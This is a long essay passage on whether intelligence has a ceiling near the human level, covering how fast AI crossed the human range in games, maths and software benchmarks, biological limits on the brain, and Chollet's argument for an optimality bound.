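times as much. If the same rule held for machines, one that was merely twice as good as a person at each step would produce 2^8 = 256 times as much, without being far ahead of people at anything in particular.

How far apart people appear also depends on the test. The people who set the Putnam pick problems that most entrants can't solve, which spreads out the scores. On a test of recognising faces or following a conversation, the entrants would all do well, and so would most other people. AI Impacts also warns that the gaps in output may partly reflect training or traits such as persistence rather than intelligence.

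### How long machines took to cross the human range

Another way to measure the human range is to time how long AI takes to cross it. In board games, this took decades. AI Impacts estimated that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from an Elo rating of about 1300 to 2800, the level of the world champion. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range, and checkers programs took about forty years to get from respectable amateur to world class. If the village idiot really is next to Einstein, these programs should have overtaken the champions soon after catching up with poor players.

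Later estimates, which start from beginners, are similar. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that the crossing took 49 years, from a 1957 program rated around 800 to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and passed the best human rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates about 38 years for checkers, and Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates more than 30 years for Go.

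Progress within those decades was uneven. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game, but six months later Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Programs took decades to get from beginner to strong amateur, then only months to pass nearly every professional.

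Programs improved faster on other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) found that they took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft, and only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories.

There is also a selection effect, which one of Alexander's readers noticed. People organise contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, so the tasks with long records are the ones where machines crossed the range of human ability slowly. Nobody charted computers overtaking people at arithmetic, because the earliest electronic computers were already faster than anyone alive.

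### Why similar brains can perform so differently

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thinks that the similarity of human brains is almost no evidence of how quickly AI will cross the human range. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have faults, such as a broken fuel tank, that a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. Someone building a first car who has nearly matched the slowest won't necessarily match the fastest soon, because they still have to invent the rocket car.

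In people the faults would be harmful mutations. Every generation adds new ones, and natural selection removes some because their carriers have slightly fewer children. In a simple model, each person is born with U new mutations that harm thinking, and each mutation a person carries reduces the expected number of children by a fraction s. The population settles where losses match gains, which happens when the average person carries

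n = U / s

of them. If U is 1 and s is 1%, that average is 100. Chance spreads people around it with a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so about one person in six carries more than 110 and about one in six fewer than 90. People would then differ noticeably in intelligence although everyone had the same basic design. Neither U nor s depends on how hard it would be for an engineer to improve the brain, so we would see this variation whether improvement was easy or nearly impossible.

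Grace takes the argument to an extreme with dead people, whose brains look much like living ones. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, but this was no sign that it would soon pass a living one. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains can look alike and still differ in what matters.

The mutation argument also limits what the other side can conclude. If Einstein simply had fewer faults than most people, his brain shows what the human design can do when it works well. A few small differences may have turned an ordinary brain into Einstein's, but a few more might not produce something far beyond him, because repairing faults is different from improving the design. How much of the variation in intelligence comes from harmful mutations is a question for genetics, and Grace says a better answer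 would allow firmer conclusions.

Matthew Barnett, in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019), adds that the figures for games mix up the ability to learn with what someone has already learned. Magnus Carlsen would beat Barnett at chess while blindfolded, but Carlsen has practised for hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly practised. Barnett thinks that people with the same background and motivation would learn at much more similar rates than their finished skills suggest. If so, the 49 years that chess programs needed were largely the time it took to match the effects of human practice. AlphaGo matched those effects in Go by playing about a hundred million games, some 2,000 times as many as Lee Sedol has played in his life.

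Practice clearly explains a lot. The Hungarian teacher László Polgár set out to show that training makes geniuses, and taught his three daughters chess from early childhood. All three became very strong, and Judit reached the world's top ten. But her best rating was about 230 points above her sister Sofia's, a gap at which the weaker player can expect about 21% of the points. AI Impacts also says that some people have to work ten times as hard as others to pass their school classes, but gives no source. Barnett attributes such differences to something like Grace's broken parts. He may be right, but it would still mean that people differ considerably in how well they learn.

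Alexander considers the possibility that Hofstadter was right even about brains. The encephalization quotient, a rough measure of animal intelligence, compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans by ratio (fivefold against threefold), but smaller by subtraction (2 points against 5).

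Alexander also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread of 450 cubic centimetres is not much less than the gap of 550 between the smallest of these brains and a large chimpanzee's. But brain size is a poor guide to individual genius. Einstein's brain weighed about 1,230 grams, slightly below the average for a man.

Alexander also suggests how people with almost equally powerful brains could differ hugely at chess. He imagines a girl with an expensive gaming computer on which her parents have blocked everything except Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of the blocks, but it manages only a couple of operations a second, no matter how fast the computer is. Playing chess with a brain that evolved for other purposes may be similarly indirect, and good players may have found ways to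 use more of their brain's power. Alexander sees driving as a problem for this explanation, because it uses abilities that evolution did give us, such as seeing objects and steering around them, yet by 2017 self-driving cars had still spent years stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

### Language models in mathematics and software

Language models have crossed the human range in contest mathematics much faster than programs did in chess. In October 2021 OpenAI reported that its best system for school word problems scored 55% on a test where a small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2024 a Google system could solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). That was silver-medal level, but the system took two to three days, while contestants get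 nine hours. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42, which is gold-medal level.

In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points at the maths Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, calls it the first perfect score by an AI, and HotNews.ro reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score.

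AI went from primary-school word problems to a perfect Olympiad score in less than five years, about a tenth of the time it took in chess. The Olympiad is for people under 20 and its scale stops at 42, so it can't rank research mathematicians or anything better than them. AI has since solved open problems that those mathematicians could not. But years are a crude measure of effort. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing written mathematics, and AI companies put far more money and computing power into those five years than anyone put into fifty years of computer chess.

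The best-known figures for software come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024 and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, about 1,440 times the figure for GPT-3.5.

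The latest time-horizon figures are imprecise because the models have become too capable for the test to measure well. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May 2026, and METR considers estimates above that unreliable with its current tasks. The overall trend is clearer: METR (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

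Time horizons rank tasks by length, not people by ability, so a horizon of 12 hours doesn't place a model at any particular point between the village idiot and Einstein. An adult who has never programmed would fail most of the tasks, however short. The psychologist Gary Marcus objects, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that software is not general intelligence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI to argue that real work at these companies is messier than METR's tasks and that the models' horizons on it are much shorter. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

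Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He added that this was still only about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that he had not changed his mind about the space above the human range.

### Is there a line at all?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reject both Yudkowsky's diagram and Hofstadter's correction. Putting minds on a line requires listing the kinds of task, deciding how much each one counts and combining the scores into one number. They argue that for any method of doing this, another method that is about equally plausible gives a very different answer.

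Suppose a person scores 60 for conversation and 20 for arithmetic, while a machine scores 30 and 90. If conversation counts three times as much as arithmetic, the person has the higher weighted average, 50 to 45. If arithmetic counts three times as much, the machine does, 75 to 30. AI systems often have such lopsided profiles, which is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel call them "strange" intelligences. METR found similar unevenness within software. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them and failed every time at another third.

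They add that one silly mistake doesn't show that a system is unintelligent, any more than falling for an optical illusion shows that a person is. A machine that scores high on an IQ test also may not have the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people.

This is a good objection to measuring distances along the line, but it doesn't rule out every ranking. A machine that scored 70 for conversation and 90 for arithmetic would beat the person however the two tasks were weighted. A superintelligence would come out ahead on almost any reasonable weighting, even if nobody could say by how much. Ranking people against each other is less arbitrary than ranking them against machines, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

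### What this means for the argument from Einstein

If the human range is narrow, the argument from Einstein is weak. His advantage over other people would be small compared with the advantage a machine might have, so it is no surprise that it did not make him a ruler. A narrow range could also mean that AI passes quickly from ordinary to superhuman ability, leaving little time to study systems at Einstein's level.

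The argument is stronger if the range of human intelligence is wide, because Einstein then had an enormous advantage and still didn't gain power. That is better evidence that intelligence doesn't bring power, at least to people who don't seek it, but it applies only to machines up to roughly his level. Alexander also found a wide range less comforting in one respect. If evolution produced such a large gap between chimpanzees and Einstein in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

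The evidence suggests that Einstein's brain was similar in design to other people's, but that he achieved far more in physics than they did. Achievement matters more than brain design for the argument from Einstein, but the relevant kind is success at gaining power, and nobody has measured how much people differ in that.

Neither answer establishes how much room there is above Einstein, and AI Impacts says explicitly that its case for a wide range doesn't address this. The size of the gap between people doesn't determine how much improvement is possible beyond the best of them. People differ enormously at mental arithmetic, where performance far above the best human was possible, but small children also differ from adults at tic-tac-toe, where good adult play can't be improved on.

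## Has the human brain reached a biological limit?

Another way to judge whether intelligence could go beyond Einstein's is to ask what limits the brain. A brain runs on food, must fit inside a skull and sends its signals along slow, noisy fibres. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, concludes from limits like these that "we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", although his own figures leave more room for improvement than that phrase suggests.

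### Energy

An adult human brain uses about 20 watts, less than many laptops but a lot for an animal. It makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20–25% of the body's energy at rest, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013). That energy share is about 8% in monkeys and apes, and 3–4% in most mammals.

Most of this energy pays for communication. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, put the ratio in their title. Thinking hard barely adds to the bill: Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) describes a review of brain scans in which active tasks used only 5% more energy than rest. The main cost is having the neurons at all. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011) found that a brain's energy use rises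 in proportion to its number of neurons, so twice the neurons would need another 20 watts:

20 joules per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 million joules a day

That is about 410 kilocalories. Needing that much could have starved a forager in a bad season, but today a large sandwich supplies it. Hofman thinks the blood supply could evolve to feed and cool a bigger brain, and cites a calculation that heat and energy alone would not limit the brain's growth until it reached ten times its present size.

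Researchers disagree widely about how close the brain's efficiency is to what physics allows. Levy and Calvert say a neuron's computation falls short of the maximum possible bits per joule by a factor of 100 million. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) puts the brain at 79% of the limit, assuming that it could run on no less than 2.37 watts. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so 2.37 watts could erase about 8 × 10^20 bits a second, or roughly nine billion for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. But Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, transmits about ten bits a second. The 79% figure seems to depend on counting nearly every fluctuation in a neuron's voltage as information.

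### Skull size and birth

Over three million years, the brains of our ancestors and their relatives grew from about 450 cubic centimetres to between 1,350 and 1,500, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024). The usual explanation for why human births are so difficult is that a baby's head has to pass through a pelvis that also has to work for walking upright. But most of the brain's growth happens after birth, and Hofman thinks an adult brain could get larger without much change to its growth in the womb. Caesarean sections have also loosened the pelvis's limit on head size at birth.

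Intelligence doesn't depend on brain size alone. A cow's brain is over a hundred times as large as a mouse's, but the cow is no cleverer. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) points out that a pilot whale's neocortex has about 37 billion neurons, while a human's has 16 billion.

### Wiring and noise

A bigger brain also needs more wiring. If each of U units connects to every other, the number of connections is

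C = U(U − 1)

Connecting every unit in a network directly to every other takes 90 connections for ten units and 9,900 for a hundred. Brains leave most of these connections out. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, which is enough for a signal to get from one module to another in about two steps.

As brains get larger, wiring takes up a growing share of the space. Grey matter is where most of the computing happens, and white matter is mostly long-distance wiring. Werbos and Wack cite a rule that holds across 59 species of mammal, in which white matter volume grows as grey matter volume to the power 1.23. Doubling the grey matter therefore takes 2^1.23 ≈ 2.3 times as much white matter.

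Longer fibres also mean longer delays, and speeding up the signals takes more energy and space. The 2011 Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes the signal only about 40% faster. At that rate, doubling the signal's speed requires an axon four times as wide, which uses four times the energy and has sixteen times the cross-section.

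Hofman combines these costs in a model of how primate brains scale. In the model, processing power peaks at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times that of a modern brain, and he puts modern humans at about two-thirds of the maximum processing power. However, the modelled peak is in the volume of the parts of the brain outside the neocortex, which the growing neocortex eventually crowds out. That volume may be a reasonable stand-in for how well a brain can integrate information, but it isn't a measurement of intelligence. The model also assumes that the brain keeps its present design.

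Using an older model that Hofman cites, Peter Cochrane and colleagues estimated that the human brain performs 20–30% below the best possible for a brain of its type, which would have about twice the volume. That optimal brain would process 25–43% more than ours. Even an improvement of this size could greatly increase scientific output. If output is the product of eight abilities, as Shockley proposed, a scientist who was 25% better at each would produce 1.25^8 ≈ 6 times as much. But nobody knows whether abilities rise in proportion to processing power.

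Packing smaller neurons closer together would shorten the wiring, but primate neurons are already small and tightly packed. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Shrinking neurons also makes them less reliable. They produce electrical pulses using tiny valves called ion channels, and heat alone can open one. A large neuron has so many channels that a few opening by mistake make little difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single faulty channel can set off a pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire about six times a second already, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than a hundred times a second.

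Of these limits, noise is the one the brain has most plausibly reached. But noise limits how small an axon can be, and Laughlin himself expects diminishing returns from putting more resources into brains rather than a hard limit.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measured a different kind of limit, the speed at which people turn information into behaviour. A fast typist writes two words a second. With five characters to a word and about one bit of information per character (English is very predictable), that makes

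2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

Other tasks give similar results. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded needs about 5.5 seconds to inspect the cube, which has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65/5.5 ≈ 12 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled deck of cards in record time requires about 18 bits per second. The highest rates in the paper's table, for reading and recognising objects, are between 28 and 50. The senses, by contrast, collect about a billion bits per second.

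According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which may carry most of a person's information. Sauerbrei accepts the figure for conscious tasks, calling those findings "airtight" in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

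A low information rate need not mean shallow thinking. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second. A chess player with 30 legal moves conveys about five bits by choosing one, because 2^5 = 32. A champion who thinks for three minutes therefore conveys about 0.03 bits per second, while a beginner who moves at random after one second conveys about five.

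People can only follow one train of thought at a time, which may be the more serious handicap. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine a thousand lines at once would have a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that we inherited this limit from early animals, whose brains steered them towards food. An animal is only in one place at a time, so it only needs to choose one direction. Zador, who wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* with LeCun, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can get around the speed limit in conscious thought.

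The slow intake also limits what a person can learn. At 10 bits per second, someone who memorised things day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections can store up to 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much, so storage capacity is unlikely to limit how much people learn.

### Working memory

Working memory is the information a person can hold in mind and use. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at "the magical number 7, plus or minus 2", as *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) recounts. Many psychologists now prefer a figure closer to four. Experts partly get around the limit by learning to group items into larger chunks. Chess masters can reconstruct most of a position from a real game after a glance, but they lose most of their advantage over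 weaker players when the pieces are placed at random.

Chunking only helps with familiar patterns, so working memory matters most for new problems. Some people can hold more in working memory than others, so its limit doesn't look like a law of nature. A chimpanzee called Ayumu beat untrained adults at remembering the positions of briefly shown numbers. People can write things down, but looking back and forth at a page is much slower than having everything in mind at once.

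### Why evolution did not make people smarter

In 1999 researchers altered a mouse gene that affects a receptor involved in memory, and the mice learned better. If such a small change helps, it is strange that evolution had not already made it. The usual explanation is that better memory has disadvantages. Later experiments found that mice with this alteration were more sensitive to lasting pain.

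Some of these trade-offs come from biology. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease, and *Genomic trade-offs* (2018) considers whether the variants that improved human thinking also cause autism and schizophrenia in some people. Other trade-offs are inherent in the task the brain performs. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevsky had trouble recognising faces because he saw each change of expression as a new pattern.

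Concentration is an example that can be put into numbers. Suppose that t seconds of work on one goal bring a benefit of 1 − e^(−0.6t), so that returns diminish, and that it takes 5 seconds to switch to another goal. The average benefit per second is

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

This is 0.075 for one second of work, peaks at 0.104 at about three seconds, and falls to 0.067 at ten. A drug that lengthens concentration would help someone who gives up too early and harm someone who already stops at the right time. Real drugs sometimes work like this. In one experiment, modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved the performance of people with lower IQs but not of those with higher ones.

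The writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel have argued from trade-offs for something close to the ceiling claim. Kelly asks about the limit of intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Hoel compares mental abilities to sliders, where pushing one up tends to pull others down. A reply to both, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, points out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, the opposite of what Hoel's comparison implies. It adds that much of what a brain gains by giving up intelligence, such as needing less food or getting along with a group, has no equivalent in a machine.

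Evolution also favours whatever leaves more descendants, not intelligence for its own sake, and a likeable person can often borrow a clever friend's ideas. So trade-offs explain why people are not smarter, but they only show that the benefits of extra intelligence didn't outweigh its drawbacks in the conditions where our ancestors lived.

### Two ceilings in nature

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), an essay in Philosophy Now, Miles argues that natural intelligence meets two hard ceilings. The first applies to animals without language. Cleverer animals are better at cheating each other, so their groups have to stay small, and small groups cannot support complex reasoning passed down through generations. The second applies to humans, who got past the first through language. Culture rather than biology then held groups together, and Miles thinks natural selection stopped favouring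 intelligence. He concludes that aliens would be no brighter than we are, however advanced their technology.

Even if selection did stop, this would not show that greater intelligence is impossible. A builder who runs out of money at the tenth floor has not learned how tall a building can be. Miles does not claim that machines must stop at the human level either. He worries that an AI could become generally intelligent without acquiring human compassion.

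### Are people near the minimum instead?

Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* argues that people have roughly the lowest intelligence that can produce a technological civilization. If a less intelligent ancestor could have built one, it would have done so first. Evolution has had too little time to change us much since farming began about 12,000 years ago, given that it took about 5 million years to get from chimpanzee-like brains to ours. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this minimum were also the maximum that physics allows.

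The point about time is right. If brains had kept growing at their average pace of the past three million years, they would have gained only about 4 cubic centimetres since farming began.

But people lived without farms for some 94% of our species' history, which Werbos and Wack put at about 200,000 years. Then, within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, people started farming independently in the Near East, China, the Americas and probably New Guinea. These populations had been apart for tens of thousands of years, so their common ancestors were probably already intelligent enough to farm. The limiting factors seem to have been climate, population and accumulated knowledge. Culture can also change test results quickly. Average IQ performance rose by about 30 points during the 20th century, far too fast for genes to explain.

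So people may be well above the minimum intelligence needed for civilization, which weakens the argument but doesn't put them near the maximum. Better evidence for a biological limit is that human brains stopped growing long before farming began. Neanderthals, who evolved separately from us for several hundred thousand years, ended up with brains about the same size as ours. Perhaps both species had reached the point where the benefits of a larger brain no longer outweighed the extra food it needed and the more dangerous births it caused.

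Selection did not stop when culture began, contrary to Miles. *Enrichment of genetic markers of recent human evolution* (2018) found signs of recent evolution unusually often among genetic variants associated with education and cognition. In 2024 the geneticists Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from about 8,400 people who had lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with DNA from about 6,500 living people. Combinations of variants now associated with higher intelligence-test scores and more schooling had become more common. There were no schools for most of that time, so it is unclear what selection was favouring, and the result covers only western Eurasia.

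The trend can also reverse. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that variants associated with more education became slightly rarer in Iceland during the 20th century because people who carried them had fewer children. Evolution is still acting on these variants, but not steadily towards greater intelligence.

### How much room do genes leave?

The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that human genes leave an enormous amount of room above any living person. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and nobody has the helpful version of all of them. In a simplified model, there are N variants, each with an equal chance of being helpful or unhelpful. The average person has N/2 helpful ones, with a standard deviation of √N/2. Somebody with all N would be above average by

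(N/2) / (√N/2) = √N standard deviations

If N is 10,000, that is 100 standard deviations. The luckiest of eight billion people would be about six standard deviations above average, with around 5,300 helpful variants. Hsu translated the 100 standard deviations into more than 1,000 IQ points, although IQ scores stop being meaningful far below that level.

The weak point is the assumption that the variants' effects keep adding up. Researchers measure these effects in people who have about half of the helpful variants, which gives little evidence about somebody who has them all. Height, for example, also depends on thousands of variants, and its standard deviation is about 7 centimetres, so the same sum would predict a person almost nine metres tall, whose skeleton could not support the weight. Two variants that each help by making neurons form more connections might do harm together. Some of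 the measured effects may also come from the homes that parents provide rather than from the child's own genes.

Hsu's best evidence comes from breeding. Wild junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, lay perhaps a dozen eggs a year, while commercial hens lay about 300. No junglefowl came close to that, so selection can go far beyond the range of the original population. But a hen needs about a day to make an egg, and breeders are now close to that limit. The genetic evidence makes it plausible that people could be somewhat more intelligent than Einstein, but we can't tell from it whether the gains would run out after five more standard deviations or fifty.

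### Which of these limits would apply to a machine?

A machine's size is not limited by a birth canal or a skull, and its builders can add working memory. The fastest nerve fibres take between 1 and 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the human cortex. Light travels about 1,000 kilometres through glass fibre in 5 milliseconds, so a computer as wide as France could have signal delays no longer than those in a human brain.

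The energy needed for communication constrains computer chips as well as brains. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) gives an example in which a chip uses about 64,000 times as much energy to fetch two numbers from memory as to add them. Noise also affects very small transistors, but engineers can change the materials or add error-correcting circuits, while evolution is limited to neurons.

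Energy limits machines too, and they are much less efficient than brains at many tasks. But companies can build more power stations to supply machines, while a brain is limited to the energy one body can get from food. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) compared the brain's 12 watts, a lower estimate than most, with the 21 million watts of the supercomputer Frontier, and argued that a superintelligence would need far more energy than civilization can supply. That argument would be strong if a machine had to copy the brain neuron by neuron, but AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that no person could, without copying a brain and with existing power supplies.

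Machines also have the problem of when to give up on one task and start another, since time spent on one can't be spent on the other. But a machine with enough hardware can run a second copy of itself and do both.

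## Is there a best possible intelligence, and are people close to it?

A computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull, but it might still face a limit that applies to every mind. For example, no learner can get more information from its evidence than the evidence contains. François Chollet thinks intelligence has a limit of this kind and that clever people are already near it.

### Chollet's argument

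Chollet made the case in a series of posts in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet writes that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". In his view, a mind converts information into skill, and the best possible mind would waste none of the information. He therefore compares improving on human intelligence to polishing a ball that is already nearly round.

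He concedes that smart individuals are not quite at the bound. He also grants that machines will be faster than people, with unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he counts these as advantages "besides intelligence", and says that people can mostly get them from external tools.

The case that intelligence has an upper bound is strong, but the claims that people are close to it and that tools make up the difference are much weaker.

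### What the ratio measures

The ratio comes from an earlier paper. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or practice data. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could do nothing but play chess. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

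skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it gets during practice. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the test differs more from the practice. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at the same task, both starting with priors of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second 0.8, their totals are 0.5 and 1.0, so the first scores twice as high.

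Chollet defines experience by how much an optimally intelligent learner could have got out of the data, so his formula requires that a best possible learner exists, but not that people are close to it. He wrote in the 2019 paper that there is "no a priori reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound". He may have good reasons for his newer view, but the definition does not support it.

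### The ideal learner

The best-known candidate for a perfect learner is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so short programs count most.

Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people would continue with 10. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) points out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. If its program is 30 bits longer, the formula gets about a billionth as much weight as "add two".

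Suppose a predictor loses log₂(1/p) bits each time it gives probability p to what happens next, so that confident mistakes lose the most. If a program K bits long correctly describes where the data come from, Solomonoff's method loses at most K bits more in total than a predictor that knew the program from the start, however long the data continue. This is because the method gives the correct program a starting weight of 2^(−K), so the probability it assigns to the data is always at least 2^(−K) times the probability the program assigns.

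No computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run for ever without producing anything and no general procedure can identify all of them. Real learners can only approximate the method.

### A case where the ball is round

Predicting a biased coin shows how quickly a learner can get close to the bound. Somebody who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time still loses about 881 bits over 1,000 flips, because each flip is partly chance. A learner who does not know the bias can use a simple rule. After h heads in n flips, it puts the chance of heads next time at

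(h + 1/2) / (n + 1)

On average this learner loses only about 5 bits more than the person who knows the bias, and it can never lose more than

(1/2) × log₂(1,000) + 1 ≈ 6 bits

About 3 of the extra bits come from the first 100 flips, and fewer than 2 from the other 900. A superintelligence that had to learn the bias from the same flips could hardly do better. Chollet is right in this case, because a rule that fits on one line is already almost optimal.

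But people often do worse than the rule. When psychologists ask people to guess a sequence like this, many guess heads about 70% of the time, so they are right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of flips. Guessing heads every time would make them right on 70%.

### A case where more computation keeps helping

Solomonoff's guarantee limits how much data a learner needs, but not how much thinking it must do. In some problems, the solver has all the data at the start and the only difficulty is the thinking.

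The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible trips. With 20 there are about 6 × 10^16, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. Better methods avoid checking every trip, and in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points. The map already contains all the information needed, but a faster computer or a better method would still let the solver handle larger problems.

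Chollet reports in his own paper that people find nearly the shortest route between cities when there are few of them, apparently by looking at the shape of the map. They do badly when there are very many cities. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest city.

Much of mathematics, engineering and planning is like this. A mathematician looking for a proof already has the axioms, and more data would not help. Chollet could reply that search is computation rather than intelligence, and that people can use computers for it. That reply is consistent with his definition, but it makes the ceiling claim much less reassuring, because an AI that was better than people only at search could still find strategies that no person would.

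In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) expects a faster mind to make better decisions, but suspects there is a limit to what it can do with a fixed amount of information.

### What the ARC tests show

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure how efficiently a solver learns. In the original version, the solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions, so players must discover both the goal and the controls. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, describes the score as a "conversion ratio" between information from the game and the player's behaviour.

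At first, people were far ahead of AI systems. When Chollet and his colleagues (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve every game, though not every person solved all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

The gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed in six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in its best run in September. In another run it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December. In the separate competition on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, the winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

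If the median person were close to the best possible player, no player could have halved the median number of actions, so ordinary people, at least, are not near the limit on these games. The result is less decisive about smart people, whom Chollet had in mind. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and took the median among those who completed each level. The best of them may have played as efficiently as Astra.

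Astra also learned from an enormous amount of data before it played the games. Chollet's formula would count any relevant data against it, so Astra could still have a lower ratio than a child. People are certainly more economical. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost 0.067 cents if bought as electricity, whereas Astra's best run cost about $19,000.

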